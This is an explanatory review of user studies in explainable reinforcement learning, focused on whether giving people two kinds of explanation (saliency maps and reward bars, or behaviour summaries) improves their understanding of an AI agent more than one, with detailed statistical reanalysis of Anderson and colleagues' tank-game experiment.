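# Do two kinds of explanation give users a more accurate understanding of an AI agent than one? Evidence from user studies

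## What the studies compare

Explainable reinforcement learning is the branch of AI research that tries to make the behaviour of AI agents understandable to people. An agent is an AI system that chooses a series of actions in an environment, such as a game or a road. Developers commonly train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards for the results, and gradually comes to favour the actions that earn more. The trained agent is often a neural network, and nobody can tell from its numbers why it made a car pull out or a game character turn left. Researchers have devised many ways of explaining such agents. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers.

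Some explanations of an agent's decision chart the rewards it expects from an action, some shade the parts of the screen that influenced its choice, and some play a clip of what would have happened had it acted differently. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, point out that researchers typically examine explanations of single decisions in isolation. That leaves open whether a person who gets two kinds of explanation understands the agent more accurately than a person who gets one.

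Experiments on this question use three kinds of condition. In the behaviour-only condition, participants watch the agent and receive no explanation. In the single-explanation condition, they also receive one kind of explanation, and in the combined condition they receive two. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) included all three conditions in one experiment, with a group for each of two explanations, a group for both and a group for neither. Researchers are still comparing one kind of explanation with two, including for systems other than agents. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), 340 participants worked out the outputs of AI models with the help of one type of explanation, another type, or a hybrid.

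A study can support the claim that one explanation is better than none without supporting the claim that two are better than one. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that people who only watch the agent score 40 out of 100, people with explanation X score 55, people with explanation Y score 42, and people with both score 56. A researcher could truthfully report that two explanations improved understanding, because the combined group scored 16 points higher than the group that only watched. But people with X alone did almost as well. To show that adding a second explanation helps, a study has to compare the combined group with the single-explanation groups, especially the one that scored higher.

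Random assignment means that chance decides which group each participant joins, so the groups initially differ only by luck. The control group, here the behaviour-only group, does not receive the treatment being tested, so it shows how well people do without it. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatment had no effect. Anderson and colleagues follow the common convention of calling a difference significant when p is below .05. A p-value above that threshold does not show that two groups are equal, since a small study can easily miss a real difference.

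### Scoring a mental model

The experimenters want to improve the participant's mental model, which is a person's internal picture of how a system works. People use this picture to explain and predict what the system does. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines it more simply as a user's understanding of the AI system. Nobody can inspect a mental model directly. The paper lists eleven ways to elicit one, including thinking aloud, sorting cards and drawing diagrams, but the experiments on agents rely mainly on three kinds of question.

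One way to measure understanding is to ask for a description. Anderson and colleagues ended each session with the request "Please describe the steps in the agent's approach or method", and researchers then checked the answers for the points a correct account would contain. These descriptions can reveal reasons as well as conclusions. But scoring them takes a lot of work, depends on the markers' judgement, and penalises people who understand more than they can put into words.

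Another way to test understanding is to have participants predict what the agent will do in a new situation, such as which of four possible targets it will attack. The prediction score is the share of questions a participant gets right, and guessing among four targets would yield 25%. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024) justifies this measure on the grounds that most explanations are supposed to help people build mental models, so success at predicting the AI measures the mental model and, through it, the explanation. The weak point is the choice of situations. If every case is easy, people who only watched the agent will do as well as anyone, so Hoffman and colleagues ask for a clear rationale for the cases a study uses.

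In the preference question, participants say which of two goals the agent values more. Amitai and colleagues showed people a simulated green car on a motorway and asked whether it cared more about high speed or about changing lanes. The preference score is the share of correct answers. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used a similar question with a third option, that the agent is indifferent between the two. They reason that a person with a correct mental model of the agent's strategy should be able to rank its goals. This is a narrower test than asking for a description, because someone could rank the goals correctly without knowing which cars on the road the agent's decisions depend on.

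The three scores do not necessarily move together. Hoffman and colleagues cite an experiment in which the people who drew adequate diagrams of a system were not the ones who predicted it well, and another in which operators ran a simulated industrial process successfully with a limited and even incorrect understanding of it. They recommend using more than one measure per study. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, similarly see promise in following prediction tasks with interviews. A comparison of one explanation with two may therefore show a gain on one measure but not on another, and both results can be correct.

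Asking people whether they understood an explanation does not measure how accurately they understand the agent. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people to name the goal of a game-playing agent with the help of four different explanations. Participants also rated how well they had understood each explanation, and these ratings did not correlate with their accuracy.

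### Policies, rewards and Q-values

An agent's policy is the set of rules that determines which action it takes in each situation. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose policy includes reversing when it meets stairs. A reward is the positive or negative number the agent receives for the outcome of an action. The vacuum might get a large positive reward for picking up dirt and a large negative one for falling downstairs, and the balance between the two could lead it to take a cautious route to dirt near the stairs.

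Rewards often arrive late, so an agent that considered only the next one would choose badly. Many agents therefore learn Q-values. The Q-value of an action a in situation s, written Q(s, a), is the agent's estimate of the total future reward it will get if it takes that action now and follows its policy from then on. Later rewards usually count somewhat less than earlier ones. The simplest agents compute a Q-value for every available action and take the action with the highest. When researchers in this field say that an agent "expects" or "prefers" something, they are normally referring only to numbers like these.

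A Q-value explains little by itself. It may be 7 for changing lane and 6 for staying put, and the obvious response is to ask why. But "why did it do that?" is an ambiguous question. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, a system that answers plain-language questions about agents, split it into three. A person may want to know what the agent attended to, that is, which features of the situation most influenced the action. Or the person may want to know what the agent expected to gain. Or the question may really be why it did not do something else, which calls for a comparison with an alternative. (Other researchers sort users' questions into why, why not, what if and how to.)

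All three concern a single decision, and an explanation of a single decision is called a local explanation. A global explanation describes the agent's overall strategy. The most common global explanation in the experiments is the behaviour summary, a short selection of moments from the agent's activity, chosen to show how it generally acts. Septon and colleagues note that a local explanation can give detail about a single choice but no information about what the agent does in other contexts.

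### How reward bars and saliency maps are made

Reward decomposition is a way of showing what the agent expected to gain. Before training, the designers divide the reward into types, for instance one for speed and one for changing lanes. The agent then learns a separate Q-value for each type, and adds them up when it has to act:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

Here c runs over the types of reward, and Q_c(s, a) is the estimated future reward of type c alone. A chart of reward bars plots these components side by side for an action. The agent selects its action by the sum of the bars, so the chart shows values the agent actually uses rather than a reconstruction made afterwards, which Septon and colleagues count in its favour. These values are estimates and can be wrong. For example, an agent may have learned to overestimate a danger. Someone trying to understand the agent needs to see such mistakes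 when they drive its behaviour.

A saliency map bears on what the agent attended to. It marks the parts of the input to which the agent's output is most sensitive, and researchers often make one by perturbation, which amounts to spoiling a bit of the picture and checking whether the output changes. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, take a frame of a video game, blur a small patch of it and run the agent's network on the blurred frame. They compare the output with the output for the original frame and record the size of the change as that patch's score. Then they do the same for a patch a few pixels further on, until they have covered the frame, and colour the picture according to the scores. The general recipe fits on one line, here in the notation of *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025):

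S(x)_p = y(x) − y(x_[p])

The input is x, the same input with feature p altered is x_[p], and y is whichever output the researcher is studying.

A saliency map depends on how the image is altered. The most basic method in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) slides a patch of one colour, such as black, across the image and measures how the Q-value of the chosen action changes. The patch removes information but also adds an edge and a colour that weren't there, which is why Greydanus and colleagues prefer to blur. Anderson and colleagues altered whole objects in their game, for example by deleting a tank or turning a friend into an enemy. They computed a separate map for each reward bar so that participants could see which objects each expected reward depended on. They told participants that a saliency map was like where the eyeballs of the AI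 fall. This comparison is useful for beginners, but a high score means only that the output changed when the researcher altered that spot.

Such a map can correct an impression formed by watching. Greydanus and colleagues studied an agent that won at the table-tennis game Pong with a shot that its opponent could not return. From watching, they concluded that the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. The saliency map for the moments before the shot showed that the agent's output depended on little except its own paddle, not even on the ball. They then proposed that the agent had exploited an opponent whose movements never varied and was executing a memorised series of moves. This second account is also an interpretation. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) counted 46 claims about agents' behaviour, in 11 papers, for which the evidence included saliency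 maps, and its title warns against treating the maps as explanations in their own right.

### An invented example: two cars change lane

A made-up case shows how these kinds of information differ. Two driving agents, A and B, each come up behind a slow lorry. Each can change lane or stay, and for each the total Q-value is 7 for changing and 6 for staying, so both change. The designers used two types of reward, one for changing lanes and one for speed, and the components look like this:

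| Agent and action | From changing lanes | From speed | Total Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A changes lane | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| A stays | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| B changes lane | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| B stays | 2 | 4 | 6 |

(Staying still earns something in the lane-changing column because a Q-value covers the future as well, and the car may change lanes later.)

A participant who watches only this manoeuvre cannot tell the agents apart, because both cars approach a lorry and pull out. The reward bars show the difference. A gets 5 of its 7 points from changing lanes, and B gets 5 of its 7 from speed. For each agent, that larger component is also the reason changing lanes scores one point more than staying. A participant who sees the bars can tell at once whether A values speed or lane changes more.

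For their experiments, Amitai and colleagues trained one car with rewards of 8 points for changing lanes, 5 for keeping to the right-most lane and 1 for high speed. They trained another with 8 points for high speed, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping to the right-most lane. Both sets of rewards encouraged frequent lane changes.

It would be a mistake to conclude that watching is useless. Narayan sets out, from earlier work on teaching people robot policies, what an ideal observer could learn from a demonstration. Write the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as lane changes and speed, and let w be the list of weights. Let μ(chosen) be the amounts of each feature that the agent's course of action collects, and μ(other) the amounts that a different course would have collected. If the agent is doing the best it can by its own rewards, its choice tells the observer that

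w · (μ(chosen) − μ(other)) ≥ 0

The weights must make the chosen course at least as good as the alternative. This inequality rules out the weights on one side of a dividing line and keeps all those on the other. When an agent pulls out from behind a lorry, it both changes lanes and gains speed. An agent that values either one could have done this, so the observer learns almost nothing about the balance between them. On an empty motorway, changing lanes gains no speed, so anyone watching both agents can tell them apart if A weaves about while B drives straight on. How much the behaviour-only group learns, and how much an explanation can add, therefore depends heavily on which scenes the experimenter shows.

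A saliency map shows which parts of the scene an agent's Q-values are sensitive to, rather than what the agent prefers. For both agents it might highlight the lorry and the gap in the next lane, because blurring either would change the Q-values. The maps could still differ, since B's output may well depend on the lorry more than A's does, and a shrewd viewer might guess something about the agents' preferences from that, but it would only be a guess. Septon and colleagues likewise object that saliency maps show which features matter, but that laypeople in particular find it hard to infer how those features affect the decision.

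Towers and colleagues trained agents in the maze game Ms. Pacman for four different goals, such as eating dots or staying alive, and asked people to identify the goal from one game situation and one explanation. With a saliency map, people were right 22.5% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing, and for every goal the most common answer was wrong. With a video of the agent's decisions from a similar moment in its training, they were right 53% of the time. With a forecast of the reward the agent expected at each of the next 40 time steps, they were right 34.9% of the time, and did well mainly on the one goal with negative rewards, which they could identify by the sign. Unlike reward bars, which split future reward by type, this forecast split it by time, so the three goals with positive rewards were hard to distinguish. The task favours explanations about the future, and a poor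 score on it does not show that saliency maps fail to help people predict an agent's next move.

### Reasons to expect a gain, and reasons to doubt it

A person given two explanations has more to build a mental model from if each supplies something the other lacks. Amitai and colleagues make this argument for combining reward bars with counterfactual outcome videos. The bars give the agent's motivation in numbers, and the videos show what would have happened on the road had the agent taken a different action. A similar argument applies to pairing a local explanation with a global one. Reward bars for one lane change don't cover the rest of the journey, while a behaviour summary covers more of it but leaves the viewer to work out the reasons.

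Educational psychologists have studied a related problem for longer, because textbooks mix words, diagrams and formulas. Malone, Susac and colleagues (2023), in *Registered reports on the role of representational competencies in multimedia learning*, note evidence that people can learn better from several representations than from one. *Training for Coherence Formation When Learning From Text and Picture* draws on Shaaron Ainsworth's framework, in which two representations may complement each other, constrain each other or be redundant. "Constrain" means that one limits how people can interpret the other, so a second representation may help in ways other than adding information. For example, a participant may think a tall speed bar means that the car is going fast at this moment, then drop that idea after seeing a clip in which the car starts slowly and speeds up later.

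A second explanation may not help if it is redundant. According to cognitive load theory, which starts from the limited capacity of working memory, every source a learner has to process takes effort. *Two types of redundancy in multimedia learning* reviews what happens when two sources give the same information, or when one of them is unnecessary. The learner puts effort into both and gains nothing from the second. For someone who has already read A's preference off the reward bars, a saliency map is redundant in this way, at least for the question about preference.

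Two sources can still divide the learner's attention when both are essential. The same review describes this split-attention effect, which arises when neither source makes sense without the other and the learner has to hold pieces of one in mind while searching the other. *Evidence-based teaching* reports a meta-analysis in which designs that put related material together improved learning by g = 0.63, or roughly six-tenths of a standard deviation. The meta-analysis compares good layouts with bad ones and doesn't directly test one explanation against two, but it suggests that a combined condition could fail because of how the experimenters arranged the screen. The same overview adds that the theory's predictions hold mainly for people with little prior knowledge, which describes most participants in studies of agents.

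A second explanation may also overload users. The principles Anderson and colleagues adopted for explaining AI to non-experts include being complete and not overwhelming the user. These two conflict, because each added explanation makes the account more complete but also makes people more likely to give up or focus on the wrong detail. Hoffman and colleagues warn that too much detail can suppress curiosity and reinforce a flawed mental model. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026) argues that too much information can fragment a person's mental model while explanations raise the feeling of understanding. If that is right, participants given both kinds of explanation could come away more confident and less accurate. This argument draws on psychology, not on an experiment with agents, and the classroom findings also come from students learning a subject, not from people working out what a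 machine will do.

Which of these effects is stronger probably depends on the question the experimenter asks. In the example of the two cars, the reward bars are enough to answer "does A value speed or lane changes more?", and adding a saliency map can only take up time and attention. To answer "will B still pull out if the lorry is replaced by a fast car?", it would help to know both that B's gain comes from speed and that its estimate depends on the vehicle ahead. The same pair of explanations might therefore improve the same people's predictions of what a car will do without improving their answers about what it values.

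## A laboratory experiment with no explanation, one kind or two

Anderson and colleagues ran their experiment at Oregon State University in September and October 2018. Four groups of participants watched the same agent make the same 14 decisions, and everyone predicted what it would do and described how it worked. The 2019 conference paper is short, but *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) gives the full marking scheme, the workload ratings and an analysis of how people made their predictions.

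Anderson and colleagues chose 124 students from 208 who had answered a survey, and paid each of them $20 for about two hours. They excluded computer science students and anyone who had taken a course in AI. Sixty-three of the participants were studying engineering. Most participants knew the kind of game they were about to watch, since 97 had spent ten hours or more on real-time strategy games, in which players command forces without taking turns.

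| Group | Condition | Shown in addition to the agent's behaviour | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Behaviour-only | Nothing | 31 |
| Saliency | Single-explanation | Saliency maps | 31 |
| Rewards | Single-explanation | Reward bars | 32 |
| Everything | Combined | Saliency maps and reward bars | 30 |

(The group sizes follow from the degrees of freedom in the journal article's statistical tests.)

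### The game and the agent

Commercial strategy games offer too many possible moves for this experiment, about 10^26 at a time in StarCraft II, and people watching them often miss the decision the researcher wants to ask about. So the researchers built their own game. The agent controls a tank in the middle of a map divided into quarters, and at each decision it must attack an object in one of them. The objects are forts, towns, cities and other tanks, some hostile and some friendly. The agent gains points when an enemy is damaged or destroyed, and loses points when the same happens to its own tank or a friendly object. Its first attack, for example, earned 121 points, 21 for damaging the target and 100 for destroying it.

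After the tank destroys something, it moves to a new map with whatever health it has left. A big fort may offer more points than a small one, but it also does more damage to the tank, which earns no more points once it is destroyed.

The agent learned by playing 30,000 games. It had six types of reward, such as damage to enemy forts and destruction of friendly forts, and a separate neural network estimated each. There were four possible targets, so participants who saw the reward bars had 24 to look at, one for each combination of target and reward type. The saliency maps came in sets of five. Each set showed how much the agent's estimate depended on the objects' health, their size, whether they were tanks, whether they were cities or forts, and which side they belonged to.

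### One decision from start to finish

Between one and six people attended each session. They began with a 20-minute tutorial that included three practice decisions, then made the 14 real ones at separate computers.

In the fourth decision, an enemy tank with low health threatened a friendly city, and there was an enemy fort elsewhere on the map. Participants saw only the map and the score. They clicked on the object they thought the agent would attack and typed a few sentences explaining why. Many chose the tank, either because it was weak or because it endangered the city. After submitting their answers, participants learned that the agent had attacked something else.

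Control participants then saw the attack and its effect on the score. Saliency participants also saw a row of maps for the action the agent had taken. Rewards participants saw the bars for all four targets, so they could compare the agent's predicted rewards for attacking the tank with those for the target it chose. Everything participants saw the bars and several rows of maps. Afterwards, all the groups answered questions about anything the agent had done wrong, and those with explanations also said which map or bar mattered most. Participants had 12 minutes for the first decision and eight for each of the others.

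Participants predicted each decision before seeing any explanation of it. When another enemy tank appeared at the seventh decision, the explanation of the fourth could help only people who had drawn a general lesson from it, for instance that the agent ignores tanks while it has other enemies to attack. The experiment therefore tests whether people can work out the agent's overall strategy from local explanations, which is harder than understanding each explanation as it appears.

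### How the researchers marked the descriptions

Anderson and colleagues built the marking scheme for participants' closing descriptions around four concepts that the agent's designers wanted it to follow, each worth 25 points:

- The agent acts consistently.
- It acts to maximise its score.
- It attacks enemies rather than friends.
- It prefers large, healthy targets (12.5 points for size and 12.5 for health).

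Other observations earned small bonuses. A participant got 10 points for noticing that the agent tends to leave enemy tanks alone, and 5 for saying that it takes future decisions into account. The scheme deducted 15 points for naming a wrong objective, such as attacking whatever is nearest, 15 for believing that the agent protects its own tank as much as possible, and 5 for most smaller misunderstandings. The main text reports 18 such codes, but the appendix lists 25, some of which carry no points and serve only as flags.

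Suppose someone wrote, "It always attacks enemies, big ones first, to get the most points." This answer would earn 25 for consistency, 25 for enemies, 12.5 for size and 25 for score, for a total of 87.5. If the writer added that the agent tries hard to stay alive, the total would fall to 72.5.

Two researchers, one of whom had helped to design the agent, separately marked a fifth of the descriptions and agreed on 90.2% of the coding. One researcher marked the rest. The size of the bonuses and deductions was a judgement call, but the comparison between groups hardly changed when the researchers tried several versions. A marker could also often have guessed the writer's group, because people who had seen reward bars tended to write about rewards, and this problem is harder to remove.

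### Two explanations against none

The Everything group scored significantly higher than the Control group (F = 8.37, p = .005). F compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, and does not directly give the size of the difference in points. But the journal article prints the table behind the test, and the difference follows from it. For two groups of 31 and 30 people whose averages differ by d points, the between-group sum of squares is

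(31 × 30 / 61) × d² = 7,847

which gives a d of about 23 points. The table also gives a within-group variance of 937.6, whose square root is the standard deviation, about 31 points.

The 23-point gap is almost the value of one of the four core concepts. At roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation, it is large for a study of this kind. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data) of about 7 to 38 points. Individual scores also varied a great deal. If they followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen Everything participant would outscore a randomly chosen Control participant about 70% of the time.

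The result is slightly weaker than the p-value suggests because the researchers randomly assigned each of the 55 sessions, rather than each person, to a treatment. People in the same session shared a tutorial and a time of day, so their scores may resemble one another, but the test treats all 61 scores as independent. This probably matters only a little, because the sessions averaged just over two people.

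By chance, the groups also differed in what their members studied. Twenty of the 30 Everything participants were engineers, compared with 12 of the 31 in Control. Within the Control group, engineers wrote somewhat better descriptions (a correlation of 0.25). If engineers had the same advantage in every group, the imbalance would account for only about 4 points of the 23-point gap. That may be an overestimate, because the correlation was slightly negative in the Everything group.

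### Two explanations against one

Anderson and colleagues saw more than one possible cause for the gap. People might have benefited from having the fullest account of the agent, which would fit earlier work by Todd Kulesza and colleagues on complete explanations. Or one explanation might have accounted for the gap while the other made little difference. To find out, they pooled the groups. Participants who had seen reward bars (Rewards and Everything) scored significantly higher than those who had not (p = .012). Participants who had seen saliency maps (Saliency and Everything) scored somewhat higher than those who had not, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = .086). The researchers took this to suggest that each explanation had its own strengths.

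Unfortunately, pooling cannot answer the question it was meant to answer. Given the standard deviation above, the two pooled differences come to about 14 points for reward bars and 9 for saliency maps. Here are three invented sets of group averages:

| Group | Pattern A | Pattern B | Pattern C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Saliency | 49 | 40 | 58 |
| Rewards | 54 | 45 | 63 |
| Everything | 63 | 63 | 63 |

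All three patterns produce the same pooled differences of 14 and 9, and the same gap of 23 between Everything and Control. In pattern A, each explanation adds the same amount whether or not the other is present. In pattern B, neither does much alone and the pair does a lot. In pattern C, reward bars alone do as well as the pair, so someone who already has the bars gains nothing from the maps. (With groups of equal size, the two pooled differences always sum to the gap between Everything and Control, wherever the single-explanation groups happen to fall.)

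Anderson and colleagues report that only the combination of explanations produced a significant improvement over Control. That counts against pattern C, because a Rewards group 23 points above Control would also have differed significantly. With groups of this size and spread, a non-significant difference must be smaller than about 16 points. On that reasoning, both single-explanation groups averaged at least 7 points below Everything.

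But chance could easily produce a difference of 7 points between two groups of about 30 people. Two groups also don't necessarily differ from each other just because one differs significantly from Control and the other doesn't. For the description score, neither paper reports a direct test of Everything against Rewards or against Saliency. The experiment gives good evidence that two explanations are better than none on this measure, but the difference in averages is only weak evidence that two are better than one.

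### What people noticed with each explanation

Of the 46 people who described the agent as trying to maximise its score, 36 had seen reward bars, although only half of all participants had seen them. Some of this advantage may come from vocabulary, because any mention of the agent assigning a score and acting on it counts as understanding maximisation. A person who has spent two hours looking at charts of expected rewards will naturally describe the agent in those terms.

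A more convincing case concerns a flaw in the agent. It greatly overestimated the penalties it would suffer for harming its own side, which the researchers called paranoia. The flaw came from the way it learned. After each action during training, the agent adjusted its estimate for each type of reward, c, by this rule:

Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_c(s, a) + α [R_c(s, a) + γ Q_c(s′, a′)]

R_c(s, a) is the reward of type c that the agent has just received, s′ is the new situation, and a′ is the action it takes there. The learning rate α was 0.1, and γ, the discount on later rewards, was 0.9. During training the agent sometimes acted at random to explore, so a′ was sometimes an attack on a friend. Suppose the estimated friendly damage from attacking an enemy fort is 0, and the agent's next, random action has an estimated friendly damage of −100. The rule changes the estimate for attacking the fort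 to 0.1 × 0.9 × (−100) = −9, although attacking the fort harmed no friends. After training, the agent stopped acting at random, but its estimates still included the penalties for random attacks on friends.

Someone watching the agent would have trouble spotting this, since it almost never attacked a friend, but the reward bars plotted the exaggerated penalties directly. Only eight people noticed the flaw, and all eight were in the two groups that saw reward bars. If the bars had made no difference, that would happen about once in 256 times. Although the researchers picked this code out because it showed an interesting difference, the bars also give an obvious way for people to have found the flaw. In the journal article's conclusion, the researchers credit the Rewards group, rather than the Everything group, with the most insight into such subtleties. There is therefore no sign that adding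 saliency maps helped on this point.

The corresponding evidence for saliency maps is weaker. The agent behaved differently when it was close to death, tending to launch a suicidal attack on whatever it could damage most. Fifteen participants noticed this, ten of whom had seen saliency maps. But about half of all participants had seen the maps, so ten or more of the 15 would have seen them by chance about 15% of the time. Chance could also explain why nine of the 13 people who said that the agent considered its future score had seen reward bars.

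Experience with strategy games correlated with better descriptions in the Control and Saliency groups (0.44 and 0.31), but not in the Rewards and Everything groups (−0.02 and −0.19). Perhaps the bars showed everyone what experienced players could work out for themselves. That would help in deciding who needs an explanation, but Control had only five people without gaming experience and Everything only four.

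### Predicting the next move

The combined condition looks much less favourable when judged by the predictions. No group was best throughout, and none improved during the session. The lack of improvement is disappointing if explanations are supposed to build a mental model over time, though large differences in difficulty between the decisions may have hidden some learning.

| Decisions | Result |
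|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5, 13 | At least 75% of Control participants predicted correctly |
| 3, 4, 7 (an enemy tank on the map) | Both groups with reward bars did better than both groups without |
| 6, 9, 11 | Control did best and Everything did worst |
| 4, 7, 10, 12 | Every group was at or below the 25% expected from guessing |

An explanation could add little at the easy decisions. At the fifth decision, for example, the map contained only one enemy, and nearly everyone predicted the attack.

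Reward bars seem to have helped most where the agent ignored an enemy tank. None of its six reward types mentions tanks, which may be why it attacked one only when there was no other enemy. People without the bars often assumed that it would want to protect a friendly city. One participant who had seen the bars reasoned instead that a fort was worth more points than a tank. Even so, only 19 people were right at the fourth decision, 13 of them from the two groups with reward bars. (Both papers also state that 77% of participants got this decision wrong. That doesn't fit with 19 correct answers out of 124, which would make it 85%.)

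At the tenth decision, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies. All 32 people in the Rewards group got it wrong, though guessing would have produced about eight correct answers. They had evidently settled on a theory that predicted a different target. One expected an attack on the big fort with the lowest health. The Everything group did best, and at least one of its members got the answer by combining the importance of the tank's own health, shown in the maps, with the expected benefit, shown in the bars. This sort of gain is the reason for giving people both explanations, but it was small, since no more than a quarter of the group answered correctly.

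The result was reversed for the sixth decision. A Control participant correctly predicted an attack on one enemy "because it is the lowest health of all of the enemy objects". An Everything participant considered the tank's own health, then which side each object was on, then a rule that the agent attacks enemies with more health, and predicted wrongly. The marking scheme awards 12.5 points for that rule, which may be true of the agent in general but gave the wrong answer here. A person can therefore earn a higher description score by learning a rule that leads to a worse prediction.

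Anderson and colleagues suggest that the Everything group did worst at decisions 6, 9 and 11 because it had too much information. The participants' comments offer some support for this, but the numbers offer very little. If all four groups were equally good and their order at each decision were random, Control would rank first and Everything last at one decision in 12. Over 14 decisions, that would happen slightly more than once on average, and at least three times in about one experiment in ten. The researchers also noticed the pattern only after seeing the results, so it is better treated as an idea to test than as a finding.

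They did not report an overall comparison of prediction scores because, they argued, the effects at different decisions would cancel each other out. That is a reasonable argument for looking at the decisions separately, but without an overall comparison, the experiment provides no evidence that two explanations improved prediction overall. Looking back at their study in *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues wrote that reward bars had helped prediction more than saliency maps had, but that results in every group were highly inconsistent.

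The scoring may have hidden some differences, because participants got no credit for a near miss, even if the agent had rated two targets almost equally. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024), by several of the same researchers, reanalyses these predictions with partial credit based on the agent's own values for the options. It argues that right-or-wrong scoring makes a study more likely to miss a real difference, because nearly everyone gets the easy decisions right and the hard ones wrong.

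### Did people use both explanations?

After each prediction, participants wrote down their reasons, which Anderson and colleagues sorted by the information people used. Some people predicted what the agent would do by imagining its explanation, for instance by picturing the tallest reward bar and clicking on the target it belonged to. Over the 14 decisions, participants did this an average of 3.5 times in the Rewards group, 3.3 times in the Everything group and once in the Saliency group.

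When participants in the Everything group imagined an explanation, they imagined reward bars alone 91% of the time. Only two of them ever imagined the saliency maps and the bars together. When predicting this way, most of the group behaved as if they had been given only one explanation, which may be why the second had so little visible effect on their predictions. The count probably misses some use of the maps, because a participant who mentioned a fort's size and health could have got the idea from a saliency map or from looking at the game.

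Reward bars may also have drawn attention away from the game. Control participants cited the current state of the map at an average of 11.6 of the 14 decisions, significantly more than the Rewards participants, who averaged 9.1. The Everything group averaged 10.4. The researchers suspected that people with bars spent too long studying them, since the bars and the game were in different parts of the screen, but they could not check this because they did not track gaze.

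### What the second explanation cost

Anderson and colleagues also asked whether seeing both explanations together took more time than the two would take separately. They took the Control group's average time and added the extra time that Saliency participants took and the extra time that Rewards participants took. The Everything group took longer than this total at all 14 decisions. It also ran out of time more often, with 17 timeouts (about 4% of its decisions) compared with 10 (0.8%) in the other three groups combined.

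The Everything group was given more than the other two groups' explanations combined, so its extra time could come from the extra maps rather than from having to combine two explanations. In the journal article, the researchers acknowledge that Saliency participants saw one row of maps, for the action the agent had taken, while Everything participants could look at four rows, which linked the maps to different types of reward. Each row had five maps, so Everything participants had 20 maps and Saliency participants had 5. The researchers recalculated the expected time for one, two, three and four rows, but without gaze tracking they couldn't tell how many rows people had read.

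The same difference affects the scores. Comparing Everything with Rewards would measure the effect of adding a large set of maps to the bars, while comparing Everything with Saliency would mix the effects of adding bars and adding more maps. With a single row of maps, the Everything group might have kept the benefit with fewer maps to study, or it might have lost whatever it gained from seeing which objects mattered to which reward.

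Participants also rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire with 21-point scales for mental demand, time pressure, frustration and the like. Those who had seen reward bars (the Rewards and Everything groups combined) reported significantly more mental demand than the Saliency group (p = .007), by about half a standard deviation. Because the comparison pools those two groups, it doesn't show whether the combination was more demanding than the bars alone.

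For time pressure, the researchers did examine the combination. They calculated an expected rating for the Everything group by the same addition they had used for time, and the group's actual ratings were higher (p = .015). That p-value deserves little weight because it comes from a paired test, which is meant for linked measurements such as two ratings from the same person, and nobody in this experiment belonged to more than one group. The timeouts are better evidence that some of the Everything group were short of time. A few participants also complained of confusion.

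Anderson and colleagues recommend making explanations available on request, so that people who find a decision obvious can skip them. In one of the team's later experiments, which used a different game and agent, Dodge and colleagues gave all participants the same explanations but had one of the two groups follow a structured review, with set questions about what should happen, what did happen and why. Participants who followed the review reported an average of 13.2 problems with the agent's reasoning, compared with 6.3 for those who did not, and a larger share of their reports were correct.

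## Adding explanations of single decisions to summaries of behaviour

Anderson and colleagues picked 14 decisions and explained the same ones to every group that got explanations. A saliency map or a chart of reward bars explains only one moment, and an agent passes through thousands, so anyone who explains single decisions has to choose which ones. In a behaviour summary, the choice of moments is itself an explanation. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, tested whether people understand an agent better when they see well-chosen moments, saliency maps or both. As far as they knew, theirs was the first user study of combined local and global explanations for such agents. Septon and colleagues later used the same design with reward bars instead of saliency maps.

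### How HIGHLIGHTS picks moments to show

Both studies relied on HIGHLIGHTS, a method that Dan Amir and Ofra Amir published in 2018. It looks for moments at which the choice of action matters a lot. The importance of a situation s is the gap between the Q-values of the best and worst available actions:

I(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a)

If the gap is small, the agent's expected reward is about the same whichever action it takes, while a large gap means the wrong action would greatly reduce future reward.

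Suppose that an agent playing Pac-Man reaches three junctions and has these Q-values (the numbers are invented):

| Situation | Left | Up | Down | Right | Best − worst | Best − second-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ghosts nearby | 30 | 29 | 28 | 27 | 3 | 1 |
| Ghost to the right | 30 | 29 | 28 | 2 | 28 | 1 |
| Ghosts above, below and to the right | 30 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 28 | 22 |

HIGHLIGHTS would favour the other two junctions over the first. If most of the game is like the first junction, randomly chosen clips will mostly show similar moments.

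The last column shows a variant that both studies used for Pac-Man. The Atari version of the game accepts nine joystick actions, some of which overlap. For example, "left" and "up-left" often move the character the same way. The agents rarely tried some of these actions, so the Q-values for those actions could be very low even if the actions were not bad. Huber and colleagues therefore measured the gap between the best action and the second-best. With this measure, only the third junction in the example stands out. The variant's weakness is that if two joystick positions do the same thing and the agent has learned both, the gap is close to zero even when every other move is fatal.

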